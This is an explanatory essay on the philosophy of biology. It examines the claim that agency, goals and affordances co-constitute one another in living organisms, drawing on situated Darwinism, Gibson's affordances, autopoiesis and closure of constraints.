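# Whether agency, goals and affordances are co-constituted in living organisms

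## What are agency, goals and affordances?

In the philosophy of biology, agency is the capacity of a system to direct its own behaviour towards goals in response to its circumstances. A goal here is a state that the system tends to reach and keep despite disturbances, and by which its behaviour can succeed or fail. An affordance, a term from the psychology of perception, is something that the surroundings allow a particular organism to do or expose it to, whether good or bad. Standing on firm ground and falling off a cliff are both affordances for a horse. Over the past decade or so, a small group of biologists and philosophers has argued that an organism's agency, goals and affordances exist only through one another, rather than as three separate things that come to interact. All three words have looser or richer meanings elsewhere, which can make this claim easy to misread.

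### Agency without a mind

In the late 1950s David Rogers, a biologist at Vanderbilt University, filmed a neutrophil, a type of human white blood cell, through a microscope as it crawled between red blood cells after a single bacterium. The bacterium zigzags, and the cell follows and eventually engulfs it. *Organisms as Agents of Evolution* (Ball 2023), a survey of the field, begins with this film because viewers can hardly help seeing a predator and its prey. Yet the cell has no nervous system and is presumably following a chemical trail.

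Whether the film shows agency depends on what agency requires. The agents people know best are other people, who act for reasons and have their goals in mind. In *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, Fulda treats this psychological agency as only the most familiar case. For him, biological agency is a theoretical term whose meaning should depend on what biology needs, not on what people ordinarily mean by "agent". According to Ball, biologists now rarely make agency conditional on conscious intention. Niche Construction's *The agency of organisms*, which comes from research on how organisms alter their surroundings, also says that agency does not imply deliberate action, a vital force in living tissue, or any rejection of mechanistic explanation.

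Agency in the biological sense requires little, as a swimming bacterium shows. The bacterium moves up a nutrient gradient or away from a toxin by varying how often its flagella (the filaments that propel it) change their motion. In *Naturalizing relevance realization*, Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) stress that it has no intentions or awareness. Its responses are habits formed over countless generations of trial and error, and it has few alternatives to choose from. They still count it as an agent because it has a repertoire, a set of actions available to it, and which action it performs depends partly on its own internal organisation and not on the stimulus alone. It can also make mistakes, since a sugar gradient outside the laboratory does not always lead to food.

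Ball illustrates what the word "agency" excludes with a thought experiment in which someone drops a cannonball and a pigeon from the Tower of Pisa. Newton's laws predict the cannonball's path. The pigeon obeys the same laws, but to predict where it will go, we have to suppose at least that it has the goal of not hitting the ground. The philosopher Denis Walsh makes a similar distinction between object theories, which explain what a thing does by laws external to it, and agent theories, which explain what it does by its pursuit of its own purposes. Researchers disagree about how simple an agent can be. Some require a nervous system, while others include bacteria but exclude viruses, which they think lack the necessary autonomy.

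### Goals

In the pigeon example, we assumed that the pigeon had a goal. Biologists need a way to tell from the outside whether a system has one, and the usual signs are persistence and plasticity. Persistence means reaching the same end despite disturbance, and plasticity means doing so by changing the route.

Fulda's example is a cheetah chasing a gazelle. If the gazelle had jumped left, the cheetah would have turned left, and if it had gone right or straight on, the cheetah would have followed. A film of one chase records a single path, which is compatible with almost any explanation. The evidence for a goal lies in the paths the cheetah would have taken if the gazelle had moved differently. More generally, if a system does A to reach goal G, then, other things being equal, it would have done B if G had required B instead. An investigator can therefore vary either the circumstances or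 the goal while holding the other fixed, and in both cases the behaviour should change to suit.

Goals also set a standard for success and failure. A cheetah that loses the gazelle has failed at something, unlike a stone that stops halfway down a slope. In Fulda's terms, the goal and the circumstances together *require* some responses and make others inappropriate, and a purely causal description includes no such requirements.

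Beyond animals that run, Fulda finds the same pattern in the regulation of body temperature and blood sugar, in embryos that develop the form of their species even when conditions vary, and in the repair of damaged DNA. He also finds it in amoebae that hunt paramecia, which are single-celled organisms that live in ponds and streams. An amoeba and Rogers's neutrophil both pursue and engulf smaller cells, but the amoeba is feeding and the neutrophil is protecting the body it belongs to. Since such similar chases can serve different goals, persistence and plasticity are better evidence that there is a goal than of which goal it is.

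Some non-living systems also pursue goals. A guided missile follows a swerving target much as a cheetah follows a gazelle, and a thermostat keeps a room at the same temperature on cold and warm nights. Fulda and most writers on the subject distinguish these systems from organisms by where their goals come from. An extrinsic goal is one that a designer or user gives the system, as engineers and soldiers do when they decide what a missile is for. An intrinsic goal arises from the system's own organisation or activity. Fulda reserves "agent" for systems with intrinsic goals, so in this usage the missile pursues a goal without being an agent.

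A goal is intrinsic if it originates in the organism itself. The organism need not have chosen the goal or be aware of it. It also need not have the goal in all surroundings, so goals can be intrinsic even if, as the co-constitution thesis holds, they depend on the organism's surroundings. The best-known account of how a living body could be the source of a goal appeals to the way organisms continually produce and maintain themselves.

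### Affordances and the experienced environment

The American psychologist James J. Gibson made the noun "affordance" from the verb "to afford". *The Theory of Affordances*, a chapter of his 1979 book on visual perception, defines the affordances of the environment as what it "offers the animal, what it provides or furnishes, either for good or ill". His first example is the ground. A surface affords support if it is nearly horizontal, nearly flat, large enough for the animal and rigid enough for its weight. A physicist could measure all four properties, but whether they amount to support depends on the animal. The surface of a pond supports a water bug but not a heavy land animal.

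Many apparently simple facts about objects also depend on the animal's body. A horizontal, flat, extended and rigid surface affords sitting if it is also knee-high, and knee height is lower for a child than for an adult. A five-inch cube affords grasping with one hand, but a ten-inch cube does not because it is wider than the span of the hand. Gibson concluded that an affordance is a fact about both the environment and the animal's behaviour, so it is neither purely objective nor purely subjective.

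An affordance does not depend on how someone perceives it or what they think of it. Someone who mistakes a closed glass door for an open doorway walks into it and gets hurt, because the door affords collision whether or not he perceives that. Affordances can be good or bad, and one thing often has both kinds. A knife affords cutting when held one way and being cut when held another.

Researchers agree on little else about affordances. Borowiecki (2025), in *Neural Mechanisms of Organism-Dependent Affordances*, complains of "definitional chaos" and finds consensus only that affordances depend on the organism and relate to action. One disagreement bears directly on co-constitution. Jaeger and colleagues define affordances relative to an agent pursuing a goal, while Gibson held that what a thing affords stays the same when the animal's needs change.

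Affordances are part of an organism's experienced environment, which biologists often call its *Umwelt*. It consists of the parts and aspects of the surroundings that make a difference to the organism's behaviour. Jaeger and colleagues illustrate it with two aquatic organisms, a paramecium and a porpoise. For the paramecium, which moves by beating the tiny hairs on its surface, water is like a syrup that it has to drill through. The porpoise hardly experiences water's viscosity, but it has to move a large body efficiently through a fluid. Its streamlined shape and flippers help it do this.

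The difference is physical, and engineers describe it with the Reynolds number, the ratio of the effects of inertia to those of viscosity. It equals a body's length times its speed, divided by the kinematic viscosity of the fluid (about one millionth of a square metre per second for water). A paramecium a fifth of a millimetre long, swimming at one millimetre per second, has a Reynolds number of about 0.2. A porpoise one and a half metres long, swimming at three metres per second, has a Reynolds number of about 4.5 million. When the paramecium stops beating its hairs, it halts almost at once, whereas a porpoise that stops swimming keeps gliding.

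The word "experienced" in this example suggests an inner life, but the example doesn't require one. The viscosity of water affects what a paramecium does whether or not the paramecium has subjective experience. Gibson disliked talk of a "phenomenal environment" because it suggests that each species lives in a private world. The example shows that what water is *for an organism* depends on the organism's size and means of propulsion, but it does not show that this also depends on the organism's goals, as the thesis requires.

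### Where the idea comes from

Several earlier thinkers held parts of the thesis, but none held all of it. In 1790, Immanuel Kant described an organism as something whose parts exist for the sake of the whole and by means of it, and produce one another. The leaves of a tree, for example, feed the branches that bear them, whereas one wheel of a watch can drive another but cannot make it. Kant thought investigators could use purpose in nature as a guide but could not know that it was there. *Living is a teleologically-constituted mode of being* (2025) recounts that most of his successors have also used purposes as a research tool, while others have tried to find a respectable place for them in nature. Defenders of co-constitution belong to the second group. They took from Kant the idea of things that exist only by way of each other, but he applied it only to the parts of an organism, not to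 the organism and its surroundings.

Jakob von Uexküll, a Baltic German biologist of the early twentieth century, gave *Umwelt* (German for "surroundings") its biological sense, and thought of an animal and its *Umwelt* as one functional unit. *A Consideration of the Relationship between Animals and Their Environment* (2017) presents his theory and Gibson's as two versions of the same mutualism. It also suggests that the unity comes in degrees, with some encounters between organism and environment far more one-sided than others.

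Gibson proposed that an ecological niche is a set of affordances, so a niche implies a kind of animal and an animal implies a kind of niche. But he added that the environment as a whole existed before animals did and does not depend on them for its existence.

Organisms select and alter the conditions under which they and their descendants live. A beaver that dams a stream, for example, raises its young beside a pond that would not otherwise exist. The American geneticist Richard Lewontin argued in the 1980s that biologists were therefore wrong to picture the environment as problems fixed in advance, which organisms then solve or fail to solve.

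Walsh drew these lines together in *Organisms, Agency, and Evolution* (2015). The University of Toronto, where he teaches, summarises the book as a return to Darwin's view that evolution arises from what organisms do in the struggle for life, against the twentieth-century view that it is fundamentally a matter of genes in populations. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, credit Walsh with the idea that an organism's goals, its repertoire and its affordances "all presuppose and generate each other". Djedovic (2020), in the Toronto doctoral thesis *From Life-Like to Mind-Like Explanation*, had already used all three to define a natural agent as a system that pursues its goals by favouring some actions in its repertoire over others as its affordances change. Jaeger and colleagues wrote in 2024 that goals, actions and affordances "co-constitute each other".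 Walsh and Djedovic co-authored that paper, and Jaeger also co-authored the 2022 one. These statements agree because collaborators wrote them, so they should not be counted as conclusions reached independently.

### The co-constitution thesis

According to the co-constitution thesis, agency, goals and affordances exist only through one another, as aspects of a single system that includes both the organism and its surroundings. On this view, a sugar gradient is an opportunity only for something that can swim along it and for which reaching sugar is better than not reaching it. Reaching sugar is a goal only for something that can respond to such gradients as leading towards sugar or away from it. Being an agent means treating one's surroundings as helping or hindering one's goals, and acting accordingly.

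One thing constitutes another when it is part of what the other thing is, whereas a cause brings the other thing about or changes it. Suppose a swamp freezes overnight and a deer can walk across it in the morning. The frost caused the swamp to afford walking, but the firmness of the surface relative to the deer's weight is part of what affording walking *is*. The thesis is that agency, goals and affordances are each part of what the others are, rather than causes of one another.

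Part of the co-constitution claim is true by definition. If agency is the capacity to direct behaviour towards goals, there can be no agency without goals. Two other parts could be false, even if we accept the definitions above. One is that something is an affordance only in relation to a goal, and the other is that something has a goal only if there are affordances for it to respond to.

Writers differ on which three things are co-constituted. The thesis as stated here concerns agency (some writers say the agent), goals and affordances. Jaeger and colleagues, like Roli and colleagues before them, speak of goals, actions and affordances, where "actions" sometimes means the organism's repertoire and sometimes what it is doing at the moment. They treat agency as the interplay of these three rather than as one of them. The two versions are closely related, but evidence for one is not automatically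 evidence for the other. For example, an animal that learns a new movement may thereby gain new affordances, which links actions to affordances. But the animal was already an agent before it learned the movement, so the case does not show that its being an agent depends on what its surroundings afford.

If agency, goals and affordances are co-constituted, a goal depends partly on how the organism relates to what its surroundings offer. An investigator would therefore not find the goal, or at least not all of it, inside the organism. This conflicts with the natural view that a goal is like the setting on a thermostat, which she could in principle find by opening the system up. Barandiaran and Rama's *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness* describes the older puzzle behind this issue, which is how a future state, such as a gazelle not yet caught, could help explain what happens now.

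The definition of a goal also affects which things can have one. If persistence and plasticity are enough, the missile has a goal as well as the cheetah, regardless of who set it. Jaeger and colleagues attribute goals only to living things, because they hold that organisms set their own goals while machines have only the purposes that people impose on them. Whether they are right depends a good deal on whether goals are connected to agency and affordances in the way they claim.

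## How are the three said to produce one another?

The most detailed account of how goals, actions and affordances depend on one another grew out of situated Darwinism, a theory of evolution that Walsh set out mainly in his 2015 book. According to Buskell and Currie in *Forces, Friction and Fractionation*, the theory's central claim is that the living world is fundamentally about organisms, understood as things with purposes. In 2024 Jaeger and colleagues, including Walsh, built on the theory by describing a cycle that they think every organism goes through, from bacteria to humans.

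### Situated Darwinism

Biologists often picture adaptation as climbing a landscape. Each position is a possible combination of traits, and its height is fitness, roughly how well an organism with those traits would survive and reproduce. Natural selection moves a population uphill until it reaches a nearby peak. Walsh (2014), in *The Affordance Landscape*, points out that in this picture the peaks are there whether or not anything lives on them, and organisms evolve in response to the landscape without changing it.

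The idea of an ecological niche often carries the same assumption. Walsh's example is a 1978 *Scientific American* article about the kiwi, a flightless bird from New Zealand with several features we usually associate with mammals. Its author, William Calder, explained that New Zealand had no mammals to fill the available niches, so birds could fill them instead. On this view, the niches existed before the kiwi occupied one. Lewontin questioned this way of thinking in the same issue.

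Walsh's main counterexample is the paramecium and the porpoise, which need such different ways of swimming that "moving through water" isn't yet a definite problem for organisms to solve. He therefore proposes that organisms adapt to affordances, and that populations evolve on an affordance landscape whose shape depends partly on the organisms themselves. He doesn't claim that the older picture can't accommodate the two animals, only that it draws attention away from what we can learn from them.

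Walsh can account for some convergent evolution, although it might seem to favour the older picture. Porpoises descend from land mammals, yet they have evolved much the same shape as fish, and the palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris argues that such convergence is everywhere. We would expect this if there were a few good designs, fixed in advance, for lineages to reach. But a porpoise and a large fish are similar in size and speed, so water has similar affordances for both, and Walsh can expect them to converge too. Convergence between organisms with very different affordances would count against him.

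Walsh's view of natural selection is more contentious. In his review of Walsh's book *Organisms, Agency, and Evolution*, published under the same title, Dupré says conservative evolutionists will find this part the most disturbing. Walsh regards selection as a "higher order effect", the sum of all the individual births, deaths and reproductions in a population. Similarly, the pressure of a gas on its container is just the sum of the impacts of individual molecules, although physicists can predict it precisely. If selection is only a sum, it isn't a further cause that produces adaptation. Walsh thinks adaptation comes instead from the plasticity of organisms, which adjust their development to their circumstances and can pass some of the adjustments on to their offspring.

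Dupré adds his own argument that selection can only apply once something else has supplied better-adapted individuals. He is sympathetic to the book, but not yet fully convinced by all its central theses. The later paper is more conventional about selection among heritable variants, which it keeps central because it stabilises useful behaviour across generations. A biologist who thinks that selection causes adaptation can therefore still accept the cycle.

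### The cycle in a bacterium

The cycle's three components are the organism's goals, its repertoire and the affordances it meets. Jaeger and colleagues mention a bacterium that encounters a nutrient gradient together with a toxin, a case simple enough to trace through the whole cycle. The details added here are illustrative and do not come from an experiment.

The cycle begins when the swimming cell senses that sugar is becoming more concentrated and that a toxin is present. The sugar is an opportunity and the toxin a danger, given the goals that a cell of this kind can pursue. Jaeger and colleagues relate affordances to all the goals an organism *may* take up, not only the one it is pursuing now, so sugar can be an opportunity even for a cell that is escaping from something. They use "arena" for the part of the experienced environment that is relevant to the organism's current task.

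One goal then has to prevail, because reaching the sugar and avoiding the toxin pull the cell in opposite directions. The weight of each goal depends on the situation. Jaeger and colleagues describe the organism as "collapsing" its set of goals to one. In a bacterium, inherited chemistry determines which goal prevails.

The organism then selects an action from its repertoire, which for a bacterium is little more than swimming on or changing direction. In animals with larger repertoires, some actions are riskier or more tiring than others, and some make sense only in a certain order. Jaeger and colleagues hold that organisms select among actions using predictive internal models. In the bacterium, the "model" is only an evolved link between rising sugar levels and swimming on, which works because more sugar has usually meant more food. Suppose the sugar has the stronger effect and the cell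 swims on.

As the cell keeps swimming, its affordances change. The toxin may be more concentrated where the cell is now, and by eating the sugar, it flattens the gradient it was following.

The altered situation in turn affects the goals and the repertoire. Avoiding the toxin may now matter more than reaching the remaining sugar, in which case the cell changes direction more often until it is moving away from the toxin. According to Jaeger and colleagues, an organism at this stage may also acquire new goals, lose old ones and learn new actions. A bacterium can do little of this during its lifetime. Jaeger and colleagues say it can develop new predictive models only through natural selection, so in bacteria this part of the cycle happens mostly over generations.

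A change can start in any of the three components. The table applies the scheme to one example of each, using the same imaginary cell.

| Illustrative change | Goals | Repertoire | Affordances |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cell gains a way to expel the toxin | Avoiding the toxin carries less weight | *Change starts here:* expelling the toxin is a new action | Sugar close to the toxin becomes safe to reach |
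| The cell is starving | *Change starts here:* reaching sugar outweighs avoiding the toxin | Long swims become too costly | A poor or risky source of sugar becomes an opportunity |
| The sugar runs out | Avoiding the toxin no longer has a rival | The cell can no longer climb the gradient | *Change starts here:* there is no sugar to reach |

The entries in the table differ in kind. Once the cell can expel the toxin, the nearby sugar immediately becomes safe to reach, because what the surroundings offer a cell depends on what the cell can do. Nothing has to travel from the cell to the sugar. But for avoidance to carry less weight among the cell's goals, something in its chemistry has to become less responsive to the toxin, and that could take many generations. Until then, the cell would keep avoiding the toxin even though the toxin could no longer hurt it.

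The entry about poor sources of sugar is open to dispute because, on Gibson's view of affordances, starvation changes what the cell does but not what the sugar affords.

### Which steps have arguments behind them

Some of the connections follow from definitions. Djedovic defines affordances as what the environment offers an agent given both its goals and its repertoire, and a repertoire as the range of actions open to the agent in a given situation. By these definitions, affordances depend on goals and repertoire, and the repertoire depends on the surroundings. He defines goals as states of affairs that agents reach reliably and plastically. This gives goals some connection with the repertoire, since a system that can do only one thing has no second route to the same end. The definition of goals does not mention affordances, so the claim that goals depend on affordances needs a separate argument.

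Jaeger and colleagues do argue for a dependence in the other direction, of affordances on goals. An organism's surroundings have indefinitely many features, and the organism has to single out the few that matter before it can do anything sensible about them. They call this relevance realization. Rules of thumb don't remove the need for it, because an organism can only apply a rule after it has somehow registered that this is the sort of situation the rule is for. A further rule for recognising situations would face the same difficulty, and so on without end. What makes a feature matter, they say, is that it helps or hinders the organism in reaching a goal. For something that had no goals, nothing would be relevant. (They also conclude that no computation could fully capture the process, which is a much stronger claim.)

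This is a good argument that goals determine which features of the surroundings matter to an organism, but it less clearly shows that goals determine what the surroundings afford. A stream may afford drinking to a deer that isn't thirsty, even though the stream is irrelevant to what the deer is doing. To conclude that goals determine affordances, we have to assume that only relevant opportunities are affordances, or define affordances as Djedovic does.

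The final step of the cycle, in which altered surroundings change the organism's goals, has the least support. According to Jaeger and colleagues, the organism perceives and assesses the new situation, which shifts the weights of its goals, adds some and makes others obsolete. They offer no experiment or quantitative model for this step. Without it the cycle is much less distinctive, because ecological psychologists already accept a shorter loop, which Heras-Escribano and De Pinedo-García (2018) set out in *Affordances and Landscapes*. An organism detects information that guides its action, the action modifies the environment, and the modified environment guides the next action. The goal can stay the same throughout this loop. A person crossing a stream on stepping stones sees a new stone within reach after every step, but still wants to get to the other side.

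How often goals change also depends on how we count them. If the bacterium's only goal is to stay alive, that goal is the same in every row of the table, and reaching sugar and avoiding toxin are means to it. If each of these counts as a goal in its own right, the bacterium's goals shift every few seconds. Jaeger and colleagues describe self-preservation as the primary goal of every living thing, but also describe a changing set of goals that can conflict. Both descriptions may be correct, but a change in surroundings can change the bacterium's goals only under the second. A defender of the thesis therefore has to show that reaching sugar is one of the cell's goals and not merely a means of survival.

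Jaeger and colleagues also expect the organism to fit its surroundings more closely as the cycle repeats. This is plausible for an animal that learns from its mistakes, but acting and responding to the results does not by itself improve the fit. Bacteria that ferment sugar, for example, make their surroundings more acidic, which can eventually stop their own growth. For the fit to improve, either learning within a lifetime or selection across generations has to favour better responses over worse ones. In bacteria it is almost entirely selection, so the claim that the cycle improves their fit depends heavily on orthodox Darwinism.

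### The same pattern at three levels

Goals, actions and affordances are the third of three interlocking triads that Jaeger and colleagues find in living things. They argue that in each triad, three aspects of a process sustain one another and none could exist alone. They call this pattern a "trialectic".

In the most basic triad, self-production, a cell builds proteins and other large molecules, maintains the internal conditions in which they work, and controls what crosses its membrane. These activities depend on one another. Proteins work only in suitable internal conditions, those conditions depend on what crosses the membrane, and the membrane's channels and pumps are themselves proteins the cell has to build. In the bacterium, sugar that enters through the membrane supplies energy and material for building more of the machinery that takes sugar in. Jaeger and colleagues trace goals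 to this kind of organisation, which philosophers of biology call closure of constraints.

Anticipation is the level above it. Its parts are the organism's predictive models, its current internal state, and what Jaeger and colleagues call effectors, through which a model influences behaviour. An effector can change which action the organism selects or what it senses. Animals that learn can also correct a model when its predictions fail. The model is a physical part of the organism in the present, and it can be wrong. So when Jaeger and colleagues describe anticipation as pulling the future into the present, they do not mean that future events act backwards in time.

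Anticipation also occurs outside individual organisms. Jaeger and colleagues give the example of economies, which are shaped partly by what people expect of them. If somebody found a way to predict the stock market, the market would immediately change in response. Jaeger and colleagues don't regard an economy as an organism, so the second pattern alone is not enough to make something a living agent.

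In Jaeger and colleagues' scheme, self-production enables an organism to have goals, anticipation enables it to pursue them, and adaptation adjusts the organism and its surroundings to each other. Goals, repertoire and affordances belong to the level of adaptation, which differs from the other two because it extends beyond the organism's body. They suggest that cognition and perhaps consciousness arose as further levels of the same kind, but acknowledge that the claim about consciousness is speculative.

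The case for self-production is much better developed than the case for adaptation. Jaeger and colleagues can draw on a formal model by the biochemist Jan-Hendrik Hofmeyr, who built on the work of the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen. Hofmeyr's model represents how the manufacture of molecules, the cell's internal conditions and transport across the membrane each depend on the others. None of the three can therefore start unless the others are already working, which Hofmeyr calls the starting problem. Biologists can also interfere with any of the three in a real cell and see how the others change.

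Jaeger and colleagues offer no comparable model of goals, repertoire and affordances. They present it as a realisation that all three triads have the same underlying dynamics, and they illustrate each with a similar diagram. But the parts of the triads are very different. A membrane pump is a physical thing that other physical things in the cell assemble, whereas an affordance isn't a thing of this sort and can't assemble a goal in that way. Goals and affordances may still, in some sense, be unable to exist without each other, but we can't infer this from the fact that enzymes and membranes couldn't. Even for enzymes and membranes, it is a further question whether the relation is more than feedback.

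### Evolution and the adjacent possible

Jaeger and colleagues extend the cycle from the life of an organism to the history of its lineage, using theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman's idea of the *adjacent possible*. This is everything that could happen next, given the current state of the world, and what does happen changes what could happen after that. On this view, evolution generates its possibilities as it proceeds, because organisms alter their affordances by responding to them. An outcome that was once improbable can become easy to reach, while another can become unreachable.

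*The World Is Not a Theorem* (2021) argues that the evolution of life has no fixed set of possibilities. On the contrasting view, all the possibilities are there from the start and evolution explores a small part of them. The paper illustrates fixed possibilities in physics with a billiard table, whose edges determine every position the balls could occupy. Given the laws of motion and a starting arrangement, a physicist can work out which positions they will occupy.

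This claim differs from the less controversial one that evolution has too many possibilities to try them all. A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which there are twenty standard kinds, so there are 20²⁰⁰, or about 10²⁶⁰, possible proteins 200 amino acids long. The universe hasn't had time to make more than a minute fraction of them. Yet we can state in advance what all of them are, because each is a sequence of 200 items drawn from a list of twenty.

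According to *The World Is Not a Theorem*, nobody can state in advance what organisms might use things for. The same protein may speed up a chemical reaction, absorb light, conduct electrons or serve as a strut in the cell's internal skeleton. A biologist who knows that it does one of these things cannot deduce the others. The paper describes an affordance as the possible use of one thing to accomplish another.

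Two of its examples are feathers and the swim bladder. Feathers first evolved to regulate body temperature, and birds' ancestors later used them for flight. The swim bladder, with which many fish control their buoyancy, probably evolved from the lungs of earlier fish. According to the paper, water got into a lung, and the fish could then use the combination of air and water in it to sense whether they would sink or rise. In both cases, a structure that already had one function made another possible. The new function presumably opened up further possibilities. For instance, a fish that can hover without effort can feed at depths where it would otherwise have to keep swimming.

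The examples fit the cycle reasonably well. A change in the body enlarges what the animal can do, the surroundings then offer it new things, and these affect which later changes in the body are useful. But biologists who don't use the concept of affordances also accept that old structures take on new functions. The paper itself classes such cases with Darwin's preadaptations and Stephen Jay Gould's exaptations, two existing terms for this. A defender of the adaptive landscape could say that feathers gave animals access to a peak that was already there. The disagreement is about whether flight was a definite possibility before anything had feathers, and the history of feathers is compatible with either answer.

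Neither example clearly involves a change of goals. A bird may fly to escape a predator or to reach food, and its flightless ancestors had to do both too. If so, feathers brought a new action and new affordances, but the goals stayed the same. One could instead say that flying became a goal in its own right, just as one could say that the bacterium has the goal of reaching sugar and not only of staying alive. To choose between these descriptions, we would need an account of what gives an organism one goal rather than another.

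## Where do an organism's goals come from?

Suppose a bacterium is swimming towards sugar. Why is reaching sugar a goal for it? On the organisational account, it is a goal because sugar sustains the chemistry by which the bacterium maintains itself. On Walsh's ecological account, it is a goal because the bacterium tends to reach sugar by whatever route is open. A selected-effects theorist would say it is a goal because ancestors that found sugar in this way left more descendants as a result. According to the biologist Daniel McShea's field theory, the bacterium gets its direction from the sugar gradient, a structure much larger than itself.

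The four accounts roughly agree about this bacterium. They differ on candle flames, salmon that die after spawning, and cells that work for a body, and on whether an organism's goals could depend on its affordances.

### Organisms that make themselves

In the early 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela coined the word "autopoiesis", from the Greek for "self" and "making", to describe how living things are organised. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produces both the components that carry out those processes and the boundary that holds the network together. For example, a cell makes its own enzymes and membrane, and could make nothing without them.

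Montévil and Mossio (2015), in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, object that this leaves the nature of the circle unclear. Many non-living processes are circular too. In the water cycle, rain fills rivers, rivers run into the sea, and the sea evaporates into clouds that produce more rain, so each thing turns into the next. Montévil and Mossio think that a cell also contains a different sort of circle, made up of things that control how other things change.

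They call these things constraints. Take any process in which A becomes B. Something else, C, is a constraint on the process over a given time scale if it meets two conditions:

- C makes a difference to how A becomes B.
- The features of C that make this difference stay the same over that time scale.

The enzyme lactase, for example, speeds up the splitting of lactose. It changes while it is bound to a lactose molecule but then returns to its original shape, so over the time the reaction takes, it is a constraint. Over much longer periods it breaks down, and something has to replace it. By contrast, a slope constrains a ball that rolls down it, but the rolling does nothing to maintain the slope.

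In a cell, constraints help to replace other constraints. A ribosome builds an enzyme by joining amino acids in the order specified by a molecule of messenger RNA. This uses up neither the ribosome nor the messenger RNA, so both are constraints on the enzyme's production, and the enzyme depends on both. Montévil and Mossio say that a set of constraints has closure if every member depends on another member and helps to produce another member, and if the set does not consist of two separate closed sets.

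RNA polymerase, the enzyme that copies DNA into RNA, completes the circle. It makes messenger RNA and the RNA in ribosomes, and because it is a protein, ribosomes have to build it. The enzymes that break down sugar also belong to the circle. Ribosomes build these enzymes, which release energy and materials that the cell needs to make more RNA and protein.

Kauffman had earlier compared this arrangement with an engine. The cylinder and piston of a steam engine constrain the expanding steam so that it does useful work, but the engine does not make these parts itself. A cell uses some of the work it gets from its constraints to make those same constraints.

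Mossio and Bich (2014) argue in *What makes biological organisation teleological?* that this kind of organisation gives organisms purposes. The effects of an organism's activity help to determine whether the organism continues to exist, and so whether the activity continues. A cell has lactase partly because lactase has been helping to sustain the cell that makes it. This doesn't require a future event to influence the present. Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009) had used the same idea to explain functions in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*. On their view, a part's function is what it contributes to the closed organisation. The goal is then the organisation's continued existence, and whatever the organisation needs to continue sets a standard by which its parts can succeed or fail.

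### Rosen's and Hofmeyr's models

Rosen had arrived at a more abstract version of closure through Aristotle's distinction between a thing's material cause (what it is made from) and its efficient cause (what makes it). Rosen represented the efficient cause as a function *f* that turns A into B. In a cell, A might be nutrients, B the cell's products, and *f* the enzymes that convert one into the other.

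The enzymes themselves need a maker, so Rosen added a function Φ that produces *f* from B. But then Φ needs a maker too, and we seem to have started an endless series. Rosen showed that under certain mathematical conditions the series can stop, because B itself can supply the function that produces Φ from *f*. The system then contains all of its own efficient causes. Rosen called such a system "closed to efficient causation" and held that a material system is an organism if and only if it is closed in this way. (He also argued that no computer could fully simulate one, which is a separate claim.)

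Montévil and Mossio accept the general idea but object that it is hard to tell which molecules in a real cell are the efficient causes. Hofmeyr's model, in which the manufacture of molecules, the cell's internal conditions and membrane transport depend on one another, is more specific. As López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) explain in *A Matter of Time*, the model is built around fabrication and assembly. In fabrication, enzymes and ribosomes make amino acid chains and other large molecules, which then fold and join into working machinery during assembly. Assembly happens largely by itself, but only if conditions such as acidity and salt concentration are right, so Hofmeyr treats the cell's internal conditions as the efficient cause of assembly.

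### From staying alive to acting

These models describe how a cell stays in existence, but they don't explain why it would leave a patch of food that is running out while it still has enough to live on. The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo raised this difficulty in 2005. A system is either autopoietic or it isn't, so autopoiesis alone doesn't explain how things could be going badly for a system that still exists.

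Di Paolo's solution was to add adaptivity, a system's ability to register that it is approaching the limits of what it can survive and to change its own state or its relation to its surroundings before it reaches them. In *Organisational teleology 2.0*, Bich (2024) similarly argues that closure of constraints is too narrow because it focuses on self-production. He grounds purposes in an organism's ability to control its internal processes and behaviour to maintain itself. The bacterium *Escherichia coli*, for instance, makes large amounts of its lactose-digesting enzymes only if lactose is present and glucose, its preferred food, is scarce. Closure explains how the cell can replace these enzymes but not when it does so, which depends on regulation.

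Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde used these ideas in *Defining Agency* (2009), where they proposed three conditions that together make something an agent:

- **Individuality.** The system distinguishes itself from its surroundings. As Segundo-Ortin (2020) points out in *Agency From a Radical Embodied Standpoint*, it does not have to be detached from them, but it does have to maintain itself as something distinct.
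- **Interactional asymmetry.** The system is at least sometimes the source of its interactions with its surroundings. A bacterium that is drifting in a current doesn't meet this condition, but one that is swimming does.
- **Normativity.** The system's interactions can succeed or fail by a standard that comes from the system itself. A muscle spasm starts in the body, but it isn't an attempt to do anything, so it can't fail.

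We might be able to check all three conditions by watching how a system behaves. But Barandiaran and his co-authors insist that a proper definition has to refer to the organisation inside the system that produces the behaviour. Walsh disagrees with them about this.

### Behaviour, ancestry and fields

For Walsh, a goal is a state that a goal-directed process tends to reach and maintain, and a process is goal-directed if it is persistent and plastic. The state doesn't have to keep the organism alive. Buskell and Currie observe that this account explains how a system achieves a goal, but not how systems with goals came to exist. They think natural selection could explain their origin.

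Selected-effects theorists define a trait's function by its history of selection. Philosophers such as Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander developed the theory in the 1980s and 1990s. The heart's function is to pump blood, not to make a thumping noise, because selection favoured ancestral hearts for pumping. A diseased heart that can no longer pump still has this function, so the theory allows for malfunction. If we extend the theory to goals, an organism's goals are the results for which selection favoured its ways of behaving.

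The behaviour of *E. coli* shows how the two accounts can differ. In the 1960s the biochemist Julius Adler found that the bacterium swims towards some chemicals that it can't use as food. If we judge only by where it goes, its goal is to reach the chemical, and it succeeds. A selected-effects theorist would say that its goal is food and that swimming to the chemical is a mistake. Fulda, who defends a version of the ecological account, also says that the goal of bacteria that swim towards glucose is nourishment. But he appeals to the cell's metabolic needs as well as its movements, and those needs are part of what the organisational account is about.

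Selected-effects theories also have trouble explaining goals that an individual acquires. Segundo-Ortin gives the examples of nail-biting and smoking, which people do on purpose even though they are useless or harmful. He uses them against a different theory, on which intentions arise through a sort of natural selection, but they are a problem for selected-effects theories too. A selected-effects theorist can reply that selection favoured a general capacity to learn from rewards, and that tobacco acts on this capacity. That explains why people can come to want cigarettes, but it is less clear that it makes smoking a goal inherited from their ancestors.

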